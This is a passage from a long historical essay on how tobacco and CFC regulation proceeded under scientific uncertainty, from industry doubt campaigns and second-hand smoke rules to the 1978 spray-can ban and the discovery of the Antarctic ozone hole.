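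Internal documents show that some people in the tobacco industry accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. After visiting American companies and research institutes in 1958, three British American Tobacco scientists reported that all but one of the people they met believed it did. In 1970 the research manager of Gallaher, a British manufacturer, told his managing director that experiments on dogs proved the case "beyond reasonable doubt". Two years later Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a twenty-year "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

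On lung cancer, the companies mainly concealed that their own scientists agreed with outside scientists. On some other matters, they knew more than outsiders did. By the early 1970s they understood that smokers of low-tar cigarettes compensate by puffing harder, smoking more or covering the ventilation holes, and so take in more tar than advertised. The Court of Appeals noted evidence that for some time they had understood this better than health officials or regulators, while selling these brands as a reassuring choice. Kessler rejected the allegation that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. But she found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents, and that one of their purposes was to avoid regulation (Finding 4034, reproduced in *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco*, 2009).

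The campaign probably affected public opinion most in its first decade. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 44% of Americans said that smoking causes cancer, and by 1968, 78% did. Public doubt may have weakened the first laws, but it can't explain why regulation stayed weak for decades after most people accepted the danger.

### Laws that blocked stronger laws

Within days of the 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, proposed compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. The rule it adopted that June would have required a warning that cigarettes may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress overrode the commission with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required one sentence on each packet from the start of 1966: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The act barred states and federal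 agencies from requiring any other health statement on packets, and it kept warnings out of advertisements until 1969.

Some industry lawyers had already seen that a warning could be useful to them. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, suggested a voluntary one, in terms he expected to shock his colleagues. In the same document, reproduced in PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, he called nicotine "an addictive drug", six months before the Surgeon General's committee declined to call smoking an addiction. Bates and Rowell report that by the late 1960s the industry had accepted warnings as protection against lawsuits. This protection proved valuable when companies later defended themselves in court. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the Stanford historian Robert Proctor described their argument that everyone had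 always known smoking was bad for them, but nobody had proof. By this argument, a smoker who fell ill had knowingly taken the risk, and the companies had not lied about it.

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements must also give time to the case against smoking. Annual consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, which the companies accepted, and most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared with the advertisements. By 1973 consumption had risen again to about 4,150. Other things also changed in those years, but the figures suggest that the messages had been reducing smoking more than the advertisements had been increasing it. The law that banned the advertisements also strengthened the packet warning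 and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

Congress also excluded tobacco from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Regulators who could restrict toys and industrial chemicals therefore could not restrict cigarettes, however good their evidence, even though smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Tobacco-growing states had senior members on the relevant committees, and more than a third of adults smoked.

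Taxes were the obvious remaining option, because they require no finding that smoking causes disease and, in rich countries, a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption by roughly 4%. But the federal tax stayed at 8 cents a packet from 1951 until 1983, by which time inflation had removed nearly three-quarters of its value. Congress doubled the tax that year and raised it in several steps to $1.01 in 2009, and many states added more.

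Britain banned cigarette advertising on television earlier, in 1965, but relied on voluntary agreements for much else, including the first packet warnings in 1971. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 paper, cites a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document indicates that companies knew such agreements were ineffective and promoted them partly to forestall binding rules. The companies also benefited because negotiating the agreements kept them in regular contact with ministers.

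### Second-hand smoke

From the 1970s, opponents of smoking made faster progress by seeking limits on where people could smoke, citing harm to those nearby. They won many of these limits on much weaker evidence than the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in smokers.

The first restrictions came before any good study of lung cancer in non-smokers. Minnesota passed a broad law in 1975, and the Nevada Senate's *Minutes of Meeting* (1975) list a bill to protect public health by restricting smoking in public places. Legislators had evidence that smoke irritates eyes and airways, complaints from non-smokers, and a reasonable suspicion that something so dangerous to smokers was not entirely safe for people nearby.

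In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported on 91,540 non-smoking wives he had followed for 14 years. Those whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about twice as often as those married to non-smokers, and wives of lighter smokers fell in between. The husbands' drinking made no difference, which counted against the idea that unhealthy households in general explained the deaths. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* describes two other early studies, from Greece and the United States, that also found higher risks, although the American result was not statistically significant.

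The Tobacco Institute said in advertisements and press releases that Hirayama had made a statistical error. Industry consultants had told it that he had not made the error and that the study was correct, according to findings quoted in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. Brown & Williamson's counsel recorded in 1981 that German and British scientists paid by the industry thought Hirayama was "a good scientist" and that his result was right.

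Honest critics still had good reasons for caution about passive smoking. The 1986 review *Passive smoking* found the published studies consistent with a 20 to 50% increase in lung cancer risk, with wide margins of error. Later pooled estimates have mostly fallen between 20 and 30%. If non-smokers die of lung cancer at the rate Hammond and Horn measured, 12.8 per 100,000 a year, a 25% increase adds about 3 deaths per 100,000 a year, compared with the 114 added by smoking cigarettes.

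An association this small is also much easier to explain away. Under Cornfield's formula, a factor that doubled the risk and occurred in half of smokers' wives but only a fifth of other wives would alone produce a relative risk of 1.25. Misreporting can also inflate the association, because smokers tend to marry smokers and some people who say they have never smoked have. Suppose that secret smokers have ten times the usual risk and make up 3% of the supposed non-smokers married to smokers, but 1% of those married to non-smokers. They would create a relative risk of about 1.17 even if a spouse's smoking had no effect. In practice most people who misreport are former or light smokers, so the bias should be smaller.

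*The relationship of cigarette smoking in Japan to lung cancer* still makes this objection. It gives two pooled estimates for Japan, 1.26 and 1.28, and suggests that diet, education and misreporting might explain most or all of the association. Its lead author, Peter Lee, has long advised tobacco companies, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it. Hackshaw, Law and Wald checked it in the *British Medical Journal* in 1997. Across 37 studies they found an excess risk of 24%, which rose to 26% after they corrected for misreporting and diet, and for other errors that had hidden part of the effect. Second-hand smoke also contains the same carcinogens that smokers inhale, and traces of them are found in the body fluids of exposed non-smokers. Without the earlier proof about active smoking, a relative risk of 1.25 would have been far less convincing.

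Official bodies accepted the link while these arguments continued. The Surgeon General's report of 1986 concluded that involuntary smoking causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and that separating smokers from non-smokers within the same air space reduces but does not eliminate exposure. In December 1992 the EPA classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. It estimated that the smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths and up to 300,000 cases of respiratory illness in infants and young children each year. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" tactics had delayed the assessment by two and a half years.

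The EPA had pooled eleven American studies and found a relative risk of 1.19. Critics objected that it used a 90% confidence interval (1.04 to 1.35) instead of the customary 95%. The agency replied that it was testing only whether smoke did harm, since nobody expected it to protect people. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 1.02 to 1.39, which still excludes a relative risk of 1, meaning no effect, but barely. The dispute illustrates Rudner's point about cut-offs.

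Tobacco companies and growers sued the EPA over its assessment. In 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, threw out the lung cancer chapters, holding that the EPA had committed itself to a conclusion before doing the research and had adjusted its methods to reach it. An appeals court reversed him in 2002, ruling that the assessment was not a final action that courts could review, and did not decide who was right about the statistics.

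By then the challenge could not change much. Congress had banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990, before the EPA's report. California banned it in most workplaces in 1995. Ireland banned it in virtually all workplaces, including pubs, in 2004, and England did the same in 2007.

Governments accepted a lower standard of evidence for harm to bystanders partly because the companies' best political argument, that adults may choose their own risks, did not work for a waitress or a child. The Roper polling organisation warned the Tobacco Institute in 1978 that what a smoker does to himself may be his own business, but what he does to a non-smoker is "quite a different matter". It called the issue the most dangerous threat the industry had yet faced.

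Banning smoking on planes and in offices also placed little burden on smokers, who could still smoke elsewhere, so little would be lost if the alarm proved false. Weaker evidence is enough to justify such a measure under both the break-even rule and Bradford Hill's scale.

Federal law limited how states could regulate cigarette labels and advertising, but left states and cities free to decide where people could smoke. Employers and airlines could restrict smoking without any new law. The industry had to fight in hundreds of places at once, often against officials it did not know.

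Evidence on heart disease later strengthened the health case against second-hand smoke. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of heart disease by about a quarter, and because the disease is so common, second-hand smoke causes many more deaths from it than from lung cancer. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 34,000 deaths from heart disease and about 7,300 from lung cancer each year in the United States.

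The tobacco companies set up a Center for Indoor Air Research to make their studies of second-hand smoke look independent, and Philip Morris's lawyers recruited European scientists under the code name Whitecoat. A chapter on second-hand smoke in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* describes this as a repeat of the 1950s strategy, and points out that sponsoring and criticising research is expensive, which favours industry over health groups. Of the 106 reviews of the subject that Barnes and Bero examined in 1998, 39 had judged second-hand smoke harmless, and authors linked to the tobacco industry had written about three-quarters of those 39.

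Rules meant to protect bystanders also reduced smoking. Fichtenberg and Glantz reported in 2002 that entirely smoke-free workplaces lowered the share of employees who smoked by about 3.8 percentage points, and that those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day.

### The settlement, the treaty and the 2009 law

In the 1990s, US states sued the tobacco companies to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. This avoided the companies' defence that smokers had chosen to take the risk, because the states were claiming for their own costs. Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement, in which the companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and make their documents public. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco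 Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet almost at once, so smokers paid for much of the settlement, and the increase worked like a tax. Most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking.

The 2006 judgment cost the companies less. During the trial, an appeals court had ruled that the government could not recover the $280 billion in past profits it sought. Judge Kessler instead barred the companies from further deception, banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered them to publish corrections. Tobacco shares reached new highs after the ruling, according to FindLaw's *A judge accepts a claim paralleling the Mafia and the tobacco industry*. Appeals then delayed the corrections, which did not appear in newspapers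 and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005 and now has more than 180 parties. They must require large health warnings, ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow, and protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it. The share of the world's adults who use tobacco has fallen from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth, but how much the treaty contributed is uncertain. Hoffman and colleagues (*British Medical Journal*, 2019) found no significant change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after countries adopted it. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries and rose in poorer ones, where tobacco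 companies had been expanding.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine in 1996. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by five to four that the agency had no power to do so. The majority relied partly on the tobacco laws Congress had passed since 1965, which it read as evidence that Congress had decided to keep control of tobacco regulation. The weak early laws therefore helped block regulation 35 years later.

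Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which Philip Morris supported. The agency can set standards for cigarettes, review new products and demand information about ingredients. The act banned sweet and fruit flavours but left menthol on sale, and it forbids the agency to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. It also partly lifted the 1970 block on state regulation of cigarette advertising by letting states restrict the time, place and manner of advertisements.

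### What happened to smoking

The US government's National Health Interview Survey gives the share of adults who smoked cigarettes around the time of each main measure.

| Year | Adults who smoked | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | Packet warning law passed |
| 1970 | 37.4% | Broadcast advertising ban passed |
| 1990 | 25.5% | Smoking ended on nearly all domestic flights |
| 1998 | 24.1% | Settlement with 46 states |
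| 2009 | 20.6% | FDA gained authority over tobacco |
| 2024 | About 10% | |

More than half of the fall in smoking came before the 1998 settlement, and about two-thirds came before the 2009 law, the strongest federal law on smoking. By the time it passed, smoking had already fallen by half. No single measure stands out in the figures, but news of the danger, higher prices and the spread of smoke-free places probably caused most of the decline before 2009.

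Holford and colleagues estimated in *JAMA* in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012. They compared actual smoking histories with a projection of how people would have smoked if the trends before the 1964 report had continued. Smoking still killed an estimated 17.7 million Americans over the same period, so the measures prevented a little under a third of the smoking deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate includes the effects of information as well as law, and it depends on a projection that nobody can check. It still gives an idea of the harm done by delay, because an earlier or faster fall in smoking would have prevented more of the 17.7 million deaths.

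### Generational sales bans

The newest proposals would end legal sales gradually by permanently banning the sale of tobacco to anyone born after a set date. The town of Brookline, Massachusetts, adopted such a rule in 2020. New Zealand passed a national version in 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024 before it took effect. The Maldives brought one into force in November 2025.

Britain is about to become the largest country to ban tobacco sales by year of birth. From 1 January 2027, under the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and other adults may not buy it for them. The ban also covers herbal smoking products and cigarette papers, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*, updated in November 2026. Ireland's health department confirmed in August that it was considering a similar ban, according to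 The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026). The next month, a member of parliament from the governing Fianna Fáil party introduced a bill that would also cover other nicotine products, according to Finnerty's *Fianna Fáil TD wants to create "smokefree generation"* (2026). In Canada the idea is still only a campaign, according to the Canadian Press news agency's *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal for a generation* (2026).

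Opponents of generational smoking bans no longer need to question the science. In *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, written for the free-market Reason Foundation, Bentley (2026) argues that these bans undermine adults' freedom and ignore the failures of prohibition. A generational ban will eventually deny one 40-year-old what a slightly older neighbour can buy, and it may give smugglers a growing market. Supporters answer that most smokers start in their teens and are addicted before they are old enough to make the adult choice Bentley wants to protect.

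## The American ban on CFC spray cans, 1974 to 1978

When American regulators banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The case against CFCs came from laboratory chemistry and computer models, which predicted damage that would build up over a century, whereas the case against cigarettes had started from patients and death certificates.

### The prediction

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and harm plants. In the early 1970s a few scientists warned that exhaust from supersonic airliners might destroy some of this ozone. CFCs seemed an unlikely threat because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. For these reasons, manufacturers used them to propel hairspray and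 deodorant.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about where CFCs eventually go. Their argument had three steps:

1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. Rain does not wash them out, because they hardly dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air lacks the short ultraviolet wavelengths that would split them. The amount already in the air roughly matched everything that industry had ever made.
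2. Air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere. At 20 to 40 kilometres, short-wave ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere before this happened.
3. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone repeatedly.

The third step takes two reactions. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) gives it up to a free oxygen atom (O):

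Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine and chlorine monoxide appear on both sides when the two lines are added, so they cancel:

O + O₃ → 2 O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. It sometimes reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which interrupts the cycle, but another reaction can free it. The process ends only when air currents carry the chlorine down to where rain can remove it. By then it has destroyed about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, a Washington think tank's article in *Resources*.

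Waiting for proof was risky because CFCs rise slowly through the atmosphere. Any ozone loss that scientists detected would keep growing for some time even if production stopped. If industry kept releasing CFCs at the same rate, their concentration would reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time.

Molina and Rowland also noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles in the stratosphere. Reactions on these particles later proved central to the ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists reported in 1985.

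Measurements could not yet test the prediction. The models implied that past releases had removed about 0.5% of the world's ozone, but natural variation of up to 5% either way would have hidden a loss that small.

### Consumers and firms move first

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC sprays immediately. The group cited a Harvard prediction of a 10% ozone loss within 15 years, according to ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated a much slower initial loss of about 0.1% a year, or about 1.5% over 15 years. Different assumptions about the growth of CFC use may explain part of the gap.

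The commission turned the petition down in July 1975 for lack of evidence. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that the month before, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, had said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon had become the first state to ban them in sprays. Gillette and others followed Johnson Wax, and firms began to advertise that their products were free of CFCs.

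CFC releases from American aerosols fell by some 41% before the federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Nearly three-fifths of the releases remained, so Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator on ozone, overstated the change when he described it as the collapse of the domestic market before any government regulation. Consumers did not cause all of the decline. A recession probably reduced sales in 1974 and 1975, and by 1977 manufacturers knew that a federal ban was coming.

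### What the industry said

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, recount that the trade journal *Aerosol Age* suggested Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, and that CFC makers bought full-page advertisements questioning the science. Several of the paper's writers worked on the later ozone treaty, so they are hardly neutral about its opponents.

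The industry's main scientific objections were reasonable in 1975. Nobody had observed a loss of ozone, the models treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, and some unknown process in the lower atmosphere might be removing CFCs before they could do harm. The manufacturers also paid for research that could answer these questions, whereas the cigarette companies' research committee had largely avoided studying cigarettes. In 1972, two years before the *Nature* paper, DuPont, the largest producer, had called other firms together to investigate what happened to CFCs after release. Nineteen companies joined the resulting programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million.

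DuPont also promised Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The cigarette companies had considered a similar pledge in 1954 and cut it from their draft. But DuPont's pledge left the burden of proof on the company's critics and did not define credible evidence, so DuPont could decide for itself whether anyone had met the condition. It did not announce an end to production until 1988.

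### The Academy's advice

The federal government had asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the theory. The Academy published two reports on 13 September 1976, according to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977). A panel under the chemist Herbert Gutowsky covered the chemistry, and a committee under the statistician John Tukey covered the consequences and policy.

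Gutowsky's panel supported the theory. It estimated that if releases continued at the 1973 rate, the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone, with half of that loss occurring within roughly 50 years. The panel was fairly certain that the true figure lay between 2% and 20%. Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* breaks down this tenfold range. Uncertainty about seven reaction rates contributed a fivefold range, the simplified single-column model a threefold range, and two other sources a twofold range each. If these errors are independent, they combine into a roughly ninefold range, close to the panel's. The panel warned that its range did not account for reactions that nobody had yet recognised.

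That warning was well founded, because the estimate had just changed for that kind of reason. During the study, Rowland, Molina and a colleague found that chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily holds chlorine in a form that doesn't destroy ozone, was more stable in sunlight than expected. Including it in the calculations cut the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.85, although nobody had yet detected the compound in the stratosphere.

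Tukey's committee thought selective regulation would almost certainly be necessary eventually, but it advised the government to wait for better measurements. If an ozone loss of more than a few per cent still looked like a major possibility, the committee wanted regulation to begin as soon as the data had improved, and within two years at most. The industry wanted a two-year delay whatever the data showed.

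The committee had calculated that halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%. A rough check gives a similar answer. If ozone loss grows by 0.1% a year, halving releases avoids about 0.05% a year, so a two-year delay adds about 0.1%. The delay might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later. By the earlier reasoning about waiting for better evidence, this is a good argument for a short delay, because the harm from waiting was tiny and the panel expected two years of vigorous research to narrow the tenfold range to fourfold or fivefold.

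But narrowing the range would help only if it could change the decision. Even with a fourfold range around 7%, an ozone loss of several per cent would still be quite likely, and the ban would mostly affect deodorants and hair products.

### The federal ban and its legal basis

Federal agencies acted without waiting for the measurements. A government task force had already recommended restrictions if the Academy confirmed the task force's findings, and on 21 September 1976 the task force unanimously urged regulators to start writing rules. The FDA and the EPA proposed a phase-out the following month. In November the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) granted the petition it had rejected 16 months earlier.

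The final rules appeared on 17 March 1978. They exempted essential uses, such as certain inhaled medicines, and took effect in stages between October 1978 and April 1979. The CPSC had estimated that the phase-out would affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers Americans bought each year.

The FDA answered the main objections at length in its rule, a copy of which is in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I* (2024). The American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, complained that no earlier regulation had rested on an "unverified scientific projection" and called this "a very dangerous precedent". It wanted more research and continued monitoring, and thought a year or two of delay would do little harm. The FDA agreed that it should not respond to every prediction, but replied that government, university and industry scientists had examined the ozone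 models closely and that tests had confirmed several parts of them. It also held that the law did not require it to "wait for actual injury to occur".

Other critics pointed to specific faults in the models. One satellite had recorded about four times as much ozone at high altitude as the models calculated. The FDA answered that so little of the total ozone lay at that height that even a large error there would hardly affect the prediction. Critics also argued that the ozone layer would heal itself, since thinner ozone lets ultraviolet light penetrate further and make new ozone lower down. The agency replied that the models already included this effect and that it offset only part of the loss.

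The FDA argued against further delay because nobody could say when the remaining questions would be settled. The Academy's two years were an estimate, and new research often raises new questions. The agencies lost little by starting early, because writing the rules took most of the two years and the first restrictions took effect a month after the Academy's deadline. The FDA also promised to suspend or withdraw the ban if new research undermined it. The agencies and the Academy therefore disagreed mainly about whether to prepare the rules while the research continued.

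Courts had recently become more willing to accept regulation of this kind. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an EPA rule that reduced the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof of actual harm. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that endangering people means something less than harming them. The agency had to justify its conclusions rationally but could base them on theoretical projections and incomplete data. Wright also treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm could count as much as a large chance of a lesser one. This is close to multiplying p by L in the break-even rule, although he gave no formula and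 set no threshold.

Congress adopted a similar standard for ozone in its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if that effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. The agency also had to consider cost and feasibility. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) reproduces the wording.

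The spray-can ban did not rest on that provision. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) attributes the ban to the Clean Air Act and dates it to 1977, but the FDA used its powers over food, drugs and cosmetics, and the EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. *Ethyl* and the amendments show that judges and legislators accepted action on a reasonable prediction, and the amendments gave the EPA authority for later rules. The Toxic Substances Control Act set a more demanding standard. The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos later failed under the Act's test of "unreasonable risk", but a risk is easier to call unreasonable when the product's benefit is as small as that of one kind of hairspray over another.

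A few other countries acted at about the same time. Sweden announced a ban in January 1978, two months before the American rules were final, and Canada and Norway also banned CFC sprays. The European Economic Community settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use from its 1976 level.

### Predictions rise and fall

Estimates of ozone loss kept changing after the Academy's report. In 1977 chemists found that a reaction between two other gases in the stratosphere ran much faster than they had thought, which made chlorine more destructive. NASA's assessment that year put the eventual loss at roughly 10 to 17%, so the FDA issued its ban when the threat seemed to be growing. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that an Academy panel had raised its own figure to 16.5%, while a British government report expressed doubt that such estimates meant much. Further revisions to the chemistry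 then lowered the figure. The NJIT timeline gives the Academy's prediction as 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% by 1984.

| Year | Source of estimate | Predicted eventual ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Academy | About 7% (range 2 to 20%) |
| 1977 | NASA | Roughly 10 to 17% |
| 1979 | Academy | 16.5% |
| 1982 | Academy | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | Academy | 2 to 4% |

The headline estimate of ozone loss more than doubled and then fell by three-quarters or more, but every later estimate was within the range that Gutowsky's panel gave in 1976. The EPA later called the results of one leading model "relatively consistent" between 1975 and 1985, with a mean loss of 12.4% and no result more than 8 points from it. That allows losses from about 4 to 20%, so the results were consistent mainly in that the model never predicted a gain in ozone. The research had not steadily narrowed the estimates as the Academy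 had hoped, which supports the FDA's doubts about waiting for an answer.

However, falling predictions of ozone loss weakened the case for further limits. The agencies had held public meetings in 1977 and 1978 on refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents. In 1980 the EPA gave notice that it was considering wider limits on CFCs, but it never adopted them. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, was also wary of new regulation, and manufacturers had organised against it.

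The spray-can ban had also removed the most visible use of CFCs without ending the threat to the ozone layer. Sprays accounted for 56% of American production of the two main CFCs in 1974 and only about 5% by the mid-1980s. World use stayed roughly level until the early 1980s, then rose again as other uses grew. Level use was not enough to protect the ozone layer, because the gases last so long that they keep accumulating. The EPA later calculated that holding the two main CFCs at their existing concentrations would require cutting emissions by about 85%.

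### How much did cheap substitutes matter?

Manufacturers could already replace CFC sprays with pumps, roll-on applicators or sprays that used hydrocarbon propellants such as butane, which cost less than CFCs. In the break-even rule, a low cost of action (C) makes action worthwhile even at a modest probability of harm. Regulators therefore did not need to know whether the ozone loss would be 2% or 20% before deciding to ban CFC sprays.

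The pattern of regulation fits this explanation well. A CFC molecule does the same damage whether it comes from a hairspray or a refrigerator, but the agencies banned only the uses they judged non-essential and easy to replace. Home refrigeration accounted for less than 1% of worldwide releases, so exempting it made little difference to emissions. Air conditioning, foams and solvents were larger sources, but efforts to regulate them stalled. Andersen and colleagues add that Mexico's aerosol industry switched to cheaper propellants to save money, with its government's support.

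The substitutes had drawbacks. Hydrocarbons are highly flammable, pumps produce a coarser spray, and compressed gases lose pressure as the can empties. CFCs do not burn, so replacing them with hydrocarbons exchanged one risk for another, the kind of trade-off Sunstein warns about. A full account of the ban's disadvantages would have to include the added fire risk.

The United States acted when most of Europe did not because American consumers had turned against CFC sprays early, environmental groups had petitioned regulators, and the agencies had laws that let them act on a prediction. Low cost cannot explain the difference, since European companies could buy the same substitute propellants. According to Andersen and colleagues, the sprays those companies sold in America after the ban contained no CFCs, even while the industry in Europe said that alternatives were unavailable.

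## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone hole, 1985 to the present

In March 1985 governments adopted a treaty to protect the ozone layer that did not require anyone to cut CFCs. By June 1990 they had agreed to phase the gases out. Between those dates, scientists found that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring and worked out why. Governments agreed on the first cuts two weeks before researchers announced the most decisive evidence of the cause, so the cuts were not simply a result of these findings.

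| Date | State of the evidence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Models predict a gradual loss of ozone, which nobody has confirmed | Vienna Convention: research and cooperation, no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large spring loss over Antarctica | None |
| Autumn 1986 | Measurements from the ground in Antarctica point towards chlorine | DuPont accepts the idea of international limits |
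| 16 September 1987 | Scientists still dispute the cause of the Antarctic loss | Montreal Protocol: CFCs to fall by half |
| 30 September 1987 | Aircraft measurements tie the loss to chlorine | None |
| March 1988 | An expert panel blames man-made chlorine for the Antarctic loss and confirms a smaller one over the north | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | The treaty's first expert reviews are complete | London: phase-out by 2000 |
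| November 1992 | Losses also appear in summer, over populated latitudes | Copenhagen: phase-out by 1996 |

### A convention without cuts

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had been running talks on an ozone treaty since 1982, but each side was proposing a rule that would mainly burden the other. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFCs in most sprays, as several of them had already done. The European Community wanted a ceiling on production capacity. It already had one, and its factories were running far enough below it that their output could keep growing.

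The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 did not settle the quarrel. It committed countries to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange, but set no limit on any chemical. An accompanying non-binding resolution, quoted by Grundmann, urged states to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable". It also asked UNEP to reopen talks on binding controls, with the aim of finishing in 1987. Governments set this timetable, which led to Montreal, before they knew about the ozone hole.

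### The discovery at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since 1957. In *Nature* on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the October average there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level, so this was a fall from about three millimetres to two. Farman had at first suspected his ageing instrument, but a replacement gave the same result.

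The Academy had most recently estimated that the world would lose 2 to 4% of its ozone over many decades. The ozone over Halley had fallen by a third in little more than a decade. The models had left out an entire process, a different kind of error from getting a reaction rate wrong.

A NASA satellite had been recording the same low values. The software that processed its data flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as probable errors, and the NASA team was still checking them when the British paper came out. In 1986 the team confirmed that the hole covered all of Antarctica.

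Benedick recounts that in 1985 the British government, which then opposed strong controls on CFCs, stopped funding its scientists' ozone work in Antarctica. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid instead. It did not want controls either, but its members wanted an answer one way or the other so they could plan.

### Rival explanations and two expeditions

Farman and his colleagues suspected CFCs, partly because the amount in the air had risen as the ozone fell. Two trends that move together are weak evidence, however, and the chemical mechanism they suggested could not account for so large a loss. By 1986 researchers were debating three main theories, each of which implied something different about the air inside the hole:

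- Chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone, with the help of icy clouds. The air should then contain a great deal of chlorine monoxide and very little nitrogen dioxide.
- The circulation of the atmosphere had changed, so that ozone-poor air was rising from below. The air should then be rich in gases that originate near the ground, such as nitrous oxide.
- The active sun of about 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. The air should then contain unusually large amounts of nitrogen dioxide.

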